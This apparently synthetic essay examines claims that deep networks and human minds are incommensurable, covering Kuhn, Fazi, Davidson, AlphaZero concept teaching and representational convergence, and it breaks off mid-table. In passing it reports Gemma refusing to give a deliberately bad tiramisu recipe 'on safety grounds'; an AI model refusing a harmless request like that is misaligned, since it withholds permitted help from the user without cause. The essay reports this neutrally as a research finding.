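# Proposed dividing lines between deep learning and human cognition, and what they imply for larger systems

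## What demarcation lines and incommensurability are

Deep neural networks are computer programs made of many layers of simple numerical units. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) lists image classification, board games, and medical and law exams among the tasks on which they have matched or outperformed people. He says it is an open question whether they do this in anything like the human way. Some philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers hold that networks and minds differ in kind, not only in degree. A demarcation line is a proposed difference in kind. Some writers draw the line at how a network encodes an image or a sentence, others at how much data it needs. A few go further and hold that human and machine thought are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

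One reason demarcation lines matter is that they could affect what we should expect from larger systems. Developers have improved their systems largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. If a demarcation line also marks a limit, this approach won't reach human ability. Otherwise, a network could do whatever a person can, even while being quite unlike one.

### How a deep network works

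A small network can tell handwritten eights from handwritten sevens. Its input is a scan of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers from 0 for white paper to 1 for black ink. Each unit in the first layer has its own set of connection strengths, called weights. It multiplies each of the 784 numbers by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. Without this cut at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding, so adding layers would not help. If the first layer has 100 units, it turns the scan into a list of 100 numbers, which the next layer processes in the same way with different weights. The last layer has one unit, which outputs a score near 1 for an eight and near 0 for a seven.

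Each of the lists along the way is a representation, a pattern of internal activity that encodes the input. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep. Early layers tend to respond to simple shapes, and later layers to more complex structures built from those shapes. Programmers choose the number of layers and units, but what a hidden unit responds to depends on the weights, which come from training.

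Training starts from random weights, so the first scores are worthless. The method that improves them is gradient descent, and a single weight is enough to show it. Suppose that for one particular eight the last hidden layer passes on the number 0.5, and that the weight w between it and the output is 0.4. The score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. It should be 1, so the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w, here −0.8: a small increase in w lowers the error, at 0.8 times the size of the increase. The rule is to move each weight against its slope by a set fraction, the step size:

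new w = w − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.5, w rises to 0.8, the score rises to 0.4, and the error falls to 0.36. Another step brings the error to about 0.20. A real network has many weights, and backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Nature* in 1986, finds the slope for each one by working back from the output layer by layer. Training repeats this over thousands of labelled scans, without anyone giving the program a definition of an eight.

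After training, what matters is generalisation, which means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. New eights and sevens by the same writers with the same pens are in-distribution, because they differ from the training scans only by chance. Suppose that all those writers were American and wrote their sevens without a crossbar. Crossed sevens from France would then be out-of-distribution, because they differ systematically from the training data. A network can do very well on the new American digits and badly on the French sevens.

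Its performance on the second depends on which rule it has learned, and the training data may not settle that. An eight has closed loops, unlike a seven, and also takes more ink. If every training scan came from the same thin pen, "closed loops mean eight" and "much ink means eight" fit the data equally well, and they give different answers only when someone writes a seven with a thick marker. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such rule over the other. Some of it comes from the network's architecture. Millière's example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the image, so that a loop in the corner counts as much as a loop in the middle. A network without that arrangement has to learn this from examples.

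Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data and the computation used to train it. It can remove a difference between a network and a person or leave it unchanged, depending on what the added data contains. In the example of the eights and sevens, a million more scans from the same thin pen would still fit both rules. A million scans from everywhere will include thick sevens and faint eights, so the ink rule will start to produce errors and gradient descent will move the weights away from it.

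### A side, a diagonal and no common unit

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both. Euclid's *Elements* gives a test for this called successive subtraction, which involves subtracting the shorter length from the longer as many times as possible, then subtracting the remainder from the shorter, and so on. With lengths of 15 and 6, two subtractions leave 3, and 3 goes into 6 exactly, so the common unit is 3.

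A square with a side of 1 has a diagonal of √2, or about 1.41421, by Pythagoras' theorem. Subtracting the side from the diagonal leaves 0.41421. That goes twice into the side and leaves 0.17157, which goes twice into 0.41421 and leaves 0.07107. Each remainder is the same fraction (√2 − 1) of the one before, so the remainder never reaches zero, and no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal.

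The two lengths can still be compared. The diagonal is longer than the side, and one can approximate their ratio as closely as one likes. It lies between 1.4 and 1.5, because the squares of those numbers are 1.96 and 2.25, on either side of 2. The same method narrows the range to between 1.41 and 1.42, then to between 1.414 and 1.415. For a square field one kilometre across, 1.414 gives the diagonal to within about 21 centimetres.

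The philosopher Kindi (1994), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, Irrationality*, shows that Greek authors took for granted that incommensurable things can be compared. A passage in Plato's *Parmenides* allows one thing to be greater or less than another with which it is incommensurable, and Aristotle writes of an "incommensurable relation of excess or defect". Kindi adds that one has to compare the side of a square with its diagonal to find them incommensurable. Greek mathematicians also called such magnitudes *alogos*, "without a ratio", but *logos* means speech and reason too, and the double sense survives in "irrational". Kindi thinks this ambiguity helped later readers to mistake a statement about units for a charge of unreason.

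### Scientific theories without a common language

The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the term "incommensurability" to scientific theories in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) described his own use of the term as broader and Feyerabend's claims for it as more sweeping. Both held that words such as "mass" or "element" often change meaning when the theory around them changes, and that nobody can then define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

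*The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the idea with the word "planet". Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. In Ptolemy's vocabulary, "planets orbit the sun" is therefore incoherent, not just false, because the sun is itself a planet. Kuhn's 1962 notion of incommensurability also included differences in which problems scientists think are worth solving and what standards they apply to solutions. Commentators now treat that part separately, as methodological incommensurability. Two scientists may both value accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, and so reasonably disagree about which theory is better.

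Feyerabend's notion was narrower and more logical. *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* works through his main example, which compares the older theory of impetus with Newton's mechanics. In the impetus theory, a thrown stone keeps moving because an inner force, the impetus, pushes it along. Newtonian momentum has the same measure, mass times velocity, but it is a result of the stone's motion, not its cause. No other Newtonian quantity of force can replace impetus either. Newtonian force is mass times acceleration, so the force on a body moving through empty space at constant speed is zero, whereas the impetus theory requires a force equal to mass times velocity. The two theories can therefore agree on every number in this domain even though impetus cannot be defined in Newtonian terms. Similarly, a network and a person could in principle give the same answer to every scan even if the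 central concept behind one's answers could not be defined in the other's terms.

Neither man concluded that incommensurability makes it impossible to choose between theories on evidence. Feyerabend considered the kinetic theory of heat, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, incommensurable with the older thermodynamics, but he held that an experiment could decisively support the kinetic theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was Brownian motion, the random jitter of small grains in a fluid, which confirmed Einstein's predictions and with them the kinetic theory.

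Kuhn had more trouble explaining how we can understand ideas that are incommensurable with our own. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that if Galileo's notions are incommensurable with ours, it is incoherent to then describe them at length. Donald Davidson made much the same complaint. In *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, Kindi (2017) follows Kuhn's replies over the years. Kuhn first suggested that scientists on either side of a divide could become translators. Later he reversed this and made the failure of translation the mark of incommensurability, so that a reader has to learn the other language instead.

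*Dubbing and Redubbing* presents Kuhn's later position. Translation in his strict sense follows a manual to replace each expression with another that has the same truth value, and for some pairs of theories no such manual exists. But a person can learn the older vocabulary as a child or an anthropologist learns a language, and become bilingual. The word in Aristotle that translators render as "motion" covers every change that has two end points, including growth. Modern physics has no term with that range, but a reader can still learn how Aristotle uses the word. Kuhn saw no barrier in principle to understanding anything that a speaker of another language can say. This seems a fair answer to Putnam. A historian who explains Galileo at length has learned Galileo's language and is teaching some of it to the reader, which does not require a manual.

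In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) extends the word "incommensurable" to the abstractions of people and of deep networks, and keeps this distinction between translating a term and interpreting it, or making it intelligible. In the example of the eights and sevens, a hidden unit may respond to a mixture of strokes and blank spaces for which English has no word. A researcher could not translate that mixture into one word, but by trying many scans she might still learn what raises and lowers the unit's activity, until she can predict its response to a new scan.

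### Four separate claims

Someone who calls deep networks fundamentally unlike human minds may mean that the mechanisms differ, that behaviour differs on some inputs, that no common measure exists for comparing the two, or that the difference limits what larger networks can achieve. Evidence for one of these claims can be very poor evidence for another.

A claim that networks differ from people can be about mechanisms, meaning how they reach an answer, or about behaviour, meaning which answers they give. Fazi makes the first kind of claim about a network that recognises handwritten zeros, contrasting the person who notices a vertical oval with the program that picks out complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels. The small network would differ from people in behaviour if it mistook a thick seven for an eight. The two kinds of claim need different evidence because different mechanisms can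 produce the same behaviour, as the loop rule and the ink rule do on every training scan.

For the same reason, similar behaviour does not establish similar mechanisms. Millière reports that people and language models both reason more accurately when a problem has familiar and plausible content, but he leaves open whether the mechanisms are similar. Differences in behaviour can also go unnoticed until someone tries the right inputs. Millière cites a 2023 result by Kosinski which suggested that GPT-3, a long-superseded language model, matched nine-year-olds on a classic test of whether someone understands that another person holds a false belief. The model failed when Ullman made small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact.

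Incommensurability is the further claim that deep learning and human cognition have no common measure, and its strength depends on how the term is used. In the geometers' sense, or in Kuhn's, it means that the two lack a shared unit or a shared vocabulary. That still allows ranking, experiments and one side learning the other's language. Researchers can, for example, give a network and a person the same thousand scans and count the mistakes. Some readers take incommensurability to mean that no comparison of any kind is possible, a much stronger claim that Kuhn rejected for scientific theories.

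A ceiling claim holds that some difference will keep networks from reaching a certain level of ability, however large they become. It is the only one of the four claims that is a forecast about scaling. It also presupposes that networks and people can be ranked on the same scale, since "below human level" would otherwise mean nothing. So a critic who holds that the two cannot be compared at all cannot consistently add that networks will always be worse. A ceiling claim is compatible with incommensurability in the weaker, geometrical sense, but neither supports the other, since the lack of a common unit does not determine which of two lines is longer.

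A difference in mechanism does not by itself limit an artificial system to the level of its natural counterpart, as aeroplanes show. Fazi notes that people say an aeroplane "flies" though they know that it and a bird take to the air in profoundly different ways. She also quotes Russell and Norvig, who write in their textbook that artificial flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics. A bird beats its wings for both lift and thrust, while an aeroplane has fixed wings and an engine to drive it forward. Yet aeroplanes fly faster than any bird and carry far heavier loads.

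Airplanes do have limits that birds lack. An airliner cannot settle on a branch, because a fixed wing gives lift only while air streams over it, so the airliner has to keep up a minimum speed until it reaches a runway. This limit comes from the fixed wing and has little to do with being unlike a bird. A helicopter is no more like a bird than an airliner is, and it can hover above the branch.

The comparison has a weak point, since speed and load have agreed units and thinking ability may not. It also refutes only an inference, so deep networks may still have a ceiling. Anyone who claims they do needs a counterpart to the minimum speed, such as a fact about how networks encode their inputs or generalise from them that rules out a stated task at every network size.

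## Fazi's claim that human and machine abstractions have no common measure

Fazi, who lectures in digital humanities at the University of Sussex, writes that the abstractive choices of people and of computing machines "cannot be measured against each other or compared by a common standard". By abstraction she means the step from many particular cases to whatever a person or a program then uses to sort new ones. She is criticizing explainable AI, whose researchers try to give people intelligible reasons for what a network does. If her argument works, some of them are trying to translate machine abstractions that can't be translated into human terms.

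### The argument in steps

Her first case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. The earlier AlphaGo had trained on millions of moves from past players' games. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and trained only against itself, and within days it played at a superhuman level. DeepMind described it as free from the limits of human knowledge. Fazi takes this to include freedom from human ways of abstracting. She says the program won because it played differently from a human.

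The other case is the network that recognises handwritten zeros by their pixel patterns. She adds that a person not only would not have abstracted those patterns but could not have. Written out in steps, her argument is roughly this:

1. A deep network forms abstractions of its own, which people did not supply and could not have produced.
2. One party can share an abstraction with another only if the two have some experience in common.
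3. People and computing machines have no experience in common.
4. So a network cannot share its abstractions with people, and anyone who tries to explain a network by translating its abstractions into human terms may find that there is nothing to translate.

Fazi also draws on the statistician Leo Breiman to support the idea that networks abstract in their own way. In 2001, Breiman contrasted two ways of modelling data. Traditional statisticians want an understandable picture of how nature turns inputs into outputs, and they simplify to get one. Machine-learning researchers leave nature's mechanism unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well. Fazi infers that a trained network is a second black box alongside nature's, rather than a simplified description of anything, and that nobody designed its contents to be read.

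The premise about common experience comes from her view of explanation as a kind of communication. She states it without defending it. She says people and machines share no "phenomenological or existential ground", meaning they share neither conscious experience nor a form of life.

The last step of Fazi's argument is more tentative than the others. She discusses a programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which aimed to pair interpretable models with interfaces that could explain a system to its users. She objects that such work treats interpretation as translation, though Kuhn had already rejected equating the two. The political theorist Langdon Winner once warned sociologists of technology that they might open the black box and find it empty. Fazi similarly warns that researchers may open the network and find nothing to render in human terms, because no human representation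 of its contents was ever possible, but she leaves this as a question for later research.

Fazi also qualifies her claim of incommensurability. She says that comparing human and machine thought is unavoidable, but that any comparison will be partial because people can only describe machines from within their own ways of knowing. She describes a network's models as beyond human expression "at present". Her claims concern the difficulty of comparing two kinds of abstraction, rather than their specific similarities and differences, so they are not strictly about cognitive science.

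These remarks are hard to reconcile with her statement that no common standard exists. With the qualifications, her claim is that comparisons between people and networks are difficult and incomplete. Few researchers in explainable AI would deny that, and most of them offer partial explanations. Her conclusion that there may be nothing to translate depends on the unqualified claim.

Her examples also differ in how well they support the first step. The network works out how to recognise a zero, but people wrote, scanned and labelled the zeros, so they had already decided what counts as one. AlphaGo Zero is a better example because people gave it the rules of the game but no examples of play. Even there, showing that people could not have produced something does not show that they cannot understand it, since most people who follow a proof of Pythagoras' theorem would never have found it themselves.

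Nothing in Fazi's argument suggests a limit on what networks can do. If a machine's abstractions really were out of human reach, that would be a limit on what people can understand. Fazi prefers to call AlphaGo Zero "non-human" or "inhuman" rather than "superhuman", but the program is better than people at winning games of Go.

### A defence from biology

Pavone and Plebe (2021), in *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain*, defend Fazi's thesis by comparing the physical structure of brains and networks, and how each learns and abstracts.

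Computers carry electricity through metals and semiconductors, which living tissue cannot use. Animals use ions instead, electrically charged atoms that pass through channels in the cell membrane. The potassium channel appeared in bacteria about three billion years ago. The sodium channel, now the most important one in nerve cells, appeared about 650 million years ago. Mammalian brains contain hundreds of types of neuron. Some cells in the retina have 500 inputs or fewer, while a Purkinje cell in the cerebellum can have well over 200,000.

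Pavone and Plebe point out that gradient descent came from mathematics, not neuroscience. When researchers have tried to copy biological learning more closely, their networks have performed worse. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent backpropagation, also worked on the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns in a more biologically plausible way, but it never performed as well. More biologically detailed variants of gradient descent have since scored well below the standard method on large tests.

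Pavone and Plebe's treatment of abstraction repeats Fazi's example of the handwritten zero almost unchanged, so it adds no independent support. Their other two comparisons establish that brains and networks are built differently and learn differently, but a further argument would have to show that these differences of mechanism leave no common measure. Their own evidence makes that harder to show, because they report it in common measures. They count the inputs to a cell, and they rank a brain-like learning rule below gradient descent by its test scores.

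They insist that neither side is better or worse and that biological and artificial solutions are "simply incommensurable". Yet they also write that AlphaGo Zero far exceeded human performance. Perhaps they mean that one can rank results on a task without ranking the designs that produced them. That position is reasonable and resembles the case of the aeroplane and the bird, but it is much narrower than a claim that human and machine cognition have no common standard.

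Pavone and Plebe use an analogy with evolution to explain how such different designs could both succeed. Engineers have to choose a network's hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers or the step size. No formula gives the right values, so engineers try some, keep what works and try again. Natural selection likewise keeps whatever variants survive, however inelegant. Such processes can reach very different solutions to the same problem, and Pavone and Plebe conclude that these solutions may have nothing in common. They acknowledge that the analogy is loose, because engineers, unlike natural selection, have a purpose.

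Pavone and Plebe extend the analogy to bats, which map their surroundings by sound, and to animals that align themselves with the earth's magnetic field for unexplained reasons. They count these too as cognitive models that may be incommensurable with ours. If they are, incommensurability is not specific to the divide between humans and machines, because it also separates humans from bats, and perhaps bats from bees.

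People used to contrast the analogue brain with the digital computer. Pavone and Plebe also concede that many philosophers now accept a broader notion of computation, which Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar call generic computation. A system computes in this sense if it processes variables according to rules that respond to certain differences within them, whatever the variables are made of. If brains work this way, both brains and computers perform generic computation.

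This concession rules out the idea that brains and computers share no description at all, but the two could still be incommensurable in the geometers' sense. The side and diagonal of a square, for example, are both lengths but have no common unit of measurement. The concession weakens the argument from physical structure more. If what matters to a computation is independent of the material, then the contrast between copper and sodium ions can't show whether a brain and a computer perform the same computation. Pavone and Plebe would need to compare the computations themselves.

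### What has to be shared

The bat example also challenges Fazi's premise about common experience, which Pavone and Plebe adopt. They observe that we know from physics how a bat perceives its surroundings, although no one can imagine or share the perception. They also mention that engineers studying bats' two-frequency sonar derived a new way to process radar images of what lies underground. So people have taken a usable method from an animal's perception without sharing the experience, though they don't know how it feels to be the bat.

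Pavone and Plebe give another example, taken from the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, of a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The network outperformed a panel of specialists and used the patient's sex among other factors. No one had noticed that the retinas of men and women differ, and the result led researchers to ask how and why they do. Pavone and Plebe present this as a benefit of having incommensurable models to learn from. But the example counts against the claim that nothing can pass between human and machine abstractions, because people could state the question raised by the network's finding in ordinary medical terms.

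Neither of two possible meanings of "common experience" makes both of Fazi's premises plausible. If it means conscious experience, a network may well have none, but it is doubtful that sharing an abstraction depends on it, since a radar engineer can use the bat's method without the bat's sensations. If it means some shared subject matter, such as a set of images or the rules of a game, communication probably does require it, but people and networks often have it, because people choose the images and write the rules.

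### Davidson's objection

A more general objection is that the idea of an untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. Donald Davidson argued for this in his 1974 essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. A conceptual scheme is a set of concepts through which someone supposedly organises experience. Davidson associated having such a scheme with having a language, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours.

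Davidson then asked what evidence anyone could have of such a language. Suppose travellers meet creatures that make elaborate noises. To have grounds for calling the noises speech, the travellers must be able to treat some of them as assertions, questions or requests about something, and in doing so they have begun to interpret them. If every attempt fails, they have no reason to think they are hearing a language. Davidson argued that for a set of sentences to fit the facts is just for them to be true, and that we have no grasp of truth independent of translation. We therefore cannot defend the idea of such a language by saying that it fits the facts in its own way.

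Davidson treated partial failures of translation separately. In his example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts but differ in the position of the smaller one. The friend may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. We can decide only by assuming that he is right about most other things, and sometimes both explanations fit. So when two people differ a little, there may be no fact about whether they have different concepts or only different opinions.

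Davidson's argument challenges Fazi's conclusion. She says that networks have abstractions and something like concept formation, but then suggests that there may be nothing in them to translate. Davidson would ask why, in that case, we should call the activity of the hidden units an abstraction rather than just a lot of arithmetic.

A good reply to Davidson's argument has two parts. Thomas Nagel gave the first in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone were like that, a philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to conclude that no concepts lay beyond their reach, and would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think that adult humans are in a better position relative to some higher mind.

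Second, networks can provide a kind of evidence that Davidson's travellers lacked. His argument assumes that interpreting speech is the only way to discover concepts, but with a network, researchers can also intervene on the internal activity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three conditions under which a pattern of activity represents some property of the input. The pattern has to correlate with the property. Removing the relevant information from the pattern has to make the network worse at its task. And inserting that information where it does not belong should make the network mistake an input for one that has the property.

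Passing those tests would show that the pattern functions as a concept, even if English has no word for it. Davidson's argument still has some force, because every test refers to a property that someone has to identify. But a researcher can identify a property by collecting examples, much as one might teach a child what a yawl is by showing them twenty. Whether people can learn a machine's concept that way is an empirical question, and one group has tried it with chess.

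### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself. Its deep network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. A search procedure uses these to explore continuations and choose a line of play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

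They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. Each position produces a list of numbers, z, at a given layer. A concept is another list of the same length, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present. As a toy example, suppose a position on the line AlphaZero chose gives (2, 5, 1) and a position on a line it rejected gives (3, 1, 1). With v = (0, 1, 0), the scores are 5 and 1, so this v picks out something that is more strongly present in the chosen line than in the rejected one.

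The real search compared whole lines of play. For every depth t up to the end of the line, the researchers required that

v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(rejected, t)

and they looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which forces most entries to zero and keeps the concept simple. (A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality trivially, so any working version has to exclude it.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. They used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones the program had learned late in training.

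As a check, they applied a similar method to concepts that people had already labelled. At the layer they mainly studied, the inequality held in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. When they pushed the network's activity along the direction for a strategic theme, AlphaZero got better at puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses these directions.

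The search produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues first filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each concept, the student was an earlier version of AlphaZero whose preferred move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on others. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

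To test for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. At the layer they mainly studied, AlphaZero's games spread over 8,269 independent directions and the human games over 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of directions found in one set of games or the other, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

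The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports only percentages for each player, but the design implies the counts in the last column.

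| Grandmaster | Before | After | Implied number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5, of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7, of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5, of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7, of 16 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The grandmaster had put the bishop on e3 at once. The detour draws the black pawn forward and weakens the cover around the king, though it looks like a wasted move. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position, which would fail if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained that the advanced pawn gave White something to attack. The grandmaster's score on puzzles for that concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

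Other lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material to gain space and saw the program's reasoning, but then rejected the corresponding move in a later puzzle because it left Black a pawn ahead.

### What the chess study leaves open

All four players improved, but their combined score rose only from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. The largest gain came from the player who started at zero, whose score could not have fallen.

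The lack of a control group is a bigger problem than the small sample. Schut and colleagues compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Without such a group, the study can't rule out that the players learned only a general lesson about the program, such as that it gives less weight to material than they do and that the quiet move is often the answer. The final puzzles may also have been easier than the first ones, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could vary. On the other hand, they noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

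The test of novelty is also limited because it compares human games with AlphaZero's games as AlphaZero's own network encodes them, and doesn't measure what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea but seldom have a chance to use it. The researchers concede that provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old trick, but they think its connection with the queen sacrifice may be new.

The filter for teachability discarded 97.6% of the concepts. Many of these were probably commonplace or of no general use, so it would be wrong to count them all as alien. But the study does not show how many machine concepts people could learn, because it was designed to find some that were likely to be learnable. It also covered only concepts that correspond to a simple direction in the network's activity, and its pupils were among the best chess players alive.

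Even so, the study is evidence against the strong reading of Fazi's conclusion. If there were nothing to convey, AlphaZero's examples should not have helped the grandmasters, unless some general lesson or an easier test explains the whole gain. The study is also consistent with her weaker claim that explanation need not be translation. The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a definition, much as Kuhn's historian learns Aristotle's vocabulary by using it.

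Fazi could answer that the grandmasters formed their own human abstractions, which happen to lead to some of the same moves. That may be so, but a chess teacher is in the same position with a human pupil, and can judge whether the pupil has grasped an idea only by what the pupil does and says with it. If using an idea in the same way is not enough to show that an abstraction is shared, it is unclear whether people share any with each other.

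### New words and alien concepts

If people can learn a machine's concepts, they may want names for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. They think existing human words mislead when applied to machine concepts. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, as a reminder that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways no one has worked out.

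Their title overstates their argument. They allow that any machine concept may be describable in ordinary language, though the description might be long and cumbersome. A new word is shorter and easier to combine with other words. Someone who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one could not easily talk about houseboats. This is a practical argument for a larger vocabulary, and it does not require that anything be untranslatable.

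They also show how to teach a language model a new word. A language model encodes each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add one new word and adjust only its numbers until prompts containing the word lead to the preferred kind of response. They tried this on Gemma, a Google language model. When asked repeatedly to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model kept choosing 5 or 7, and after a hundred guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found it. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. A new word that meant "diverse" made the guesses much more varied.

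That experiment carries a human concept into a machine. Only one of the three experiments by Hewitt and colleagues goes the other way. They trained a word to stand for what Gemma itself rates as a good response. When they asked for responses that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma rated its answers 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for the opposite, the average was 3.2. Asked for a bad recipe for tiramisu, Gemma declined to give any recipe on safety grounds, and refusals were among the responses it often rated lowest. The researchers therefore learned something about the model from the word, but the difference in ratings is modest, the model rated its own answers, and the finding could be reported in plain English.

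None of this settles how many machine concepts are alien, meaning that no human could learn them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is true, few of the concepts that matter to a network's success are alien. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal causes, cannot succeed unless the principle holds. That gives researchers a reason to adopt it as a working assumption, but it is not evidence that the principle is true, since mechanistic interpretability might fail.

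Mathematics may offer a harder test than chess. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof, obtained with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. According to the paper, the proof came with some seventeen million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two Lean organisations certified the next day that it proves the standard statement. Mathematicians then had public grounds for accepting the theorem, and a standard of correctness in common with the machine. But they did not yet understand the proof, because they still had to work out which of its ideas matter and where else those might lead.

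It would be premature to call the ideas in such a proof alien just because nobody has yet explained them. Hadari and Koberda distinguish the concepts a community has already articulated from those it could reach in a given time with its present capacities, those it could reach with unlimited time, and those that are merely logically possible. They accept that some ways of organising concepts may always lie beyond a community's capacities. But a failed search for a translation shows only that people could not find one with the time and methods they had. The Greeks concluded that the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because they had a proof that the remainders never reach zero, not because they had tried many units without success. Nobody has offered a comparable proof for the abstractions of people and machines.

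## Whether representations converge as models grow

A permanent line between networks and minds would be hard to defend if all capable systems came to encode the world in much the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, training data and goals are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph and a caption are two shadows of one event, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the event. If they are right, and people also encode reality fairly accurately, scaling should shrink many of the differences between networks and people.

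### Why larger networks might agree

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. A rule that tells eights from sevens by the amount of ink, for instance, doesn't help tell a six from a nine. Second, a larger network can compute more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. Two small networks that both miss the best solution may miss it in different ways. Third, networks have an inductive bias towards simple rules, which Huh and colleagues think gets stronger with size. This bias would keep a very large network from using its spare capacity on a needlessly odd solution.

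They also prove convergence for an idealised world made of separate events. A network in this world learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Its best solution gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to the pair's pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose that lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of time windows and occur together in 0.5%. Unrelated events that were equally common would occur together in 0.01% of windows, so lightning and thunder coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance. The natural logarithm of this ratio is about 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, the two pictures occur together as often as the two captions do. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions will therefore both arrive at 3.9.

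Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech" as easily as the sentence does. Huh and colleagues accept that the proof does not cover such cases. They suggest that two models will agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that the encodings of different models align but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that representations can't converge to the probabilities of events, because those probabilities are not a representation. The idealised proof partly answers this objection by specifying the set of similarities that representations converge to, but it assumes that pictures and captions carry the same information.

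### How to measure agreement between two networks

The units of two networks seldom correspond one to one, and one network may encode an input in many more numbers than the other. Researchers therefore compare the relations between inputs, which does not require matching units. Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, this measure counts how many of the k closest items in one network are also among the k closest in the other.

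Suppose a vision model has encoded photographs of five things, a language model has encoded their captions, and k = 2. For simplicity, each model places the items along a single line.

| Item | Position, vision | Two nearest, vision | Position, language | Two nearest, language | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, wolf | 5 | dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | 3 | wolf, cat | 6 | cat, car | 1 |
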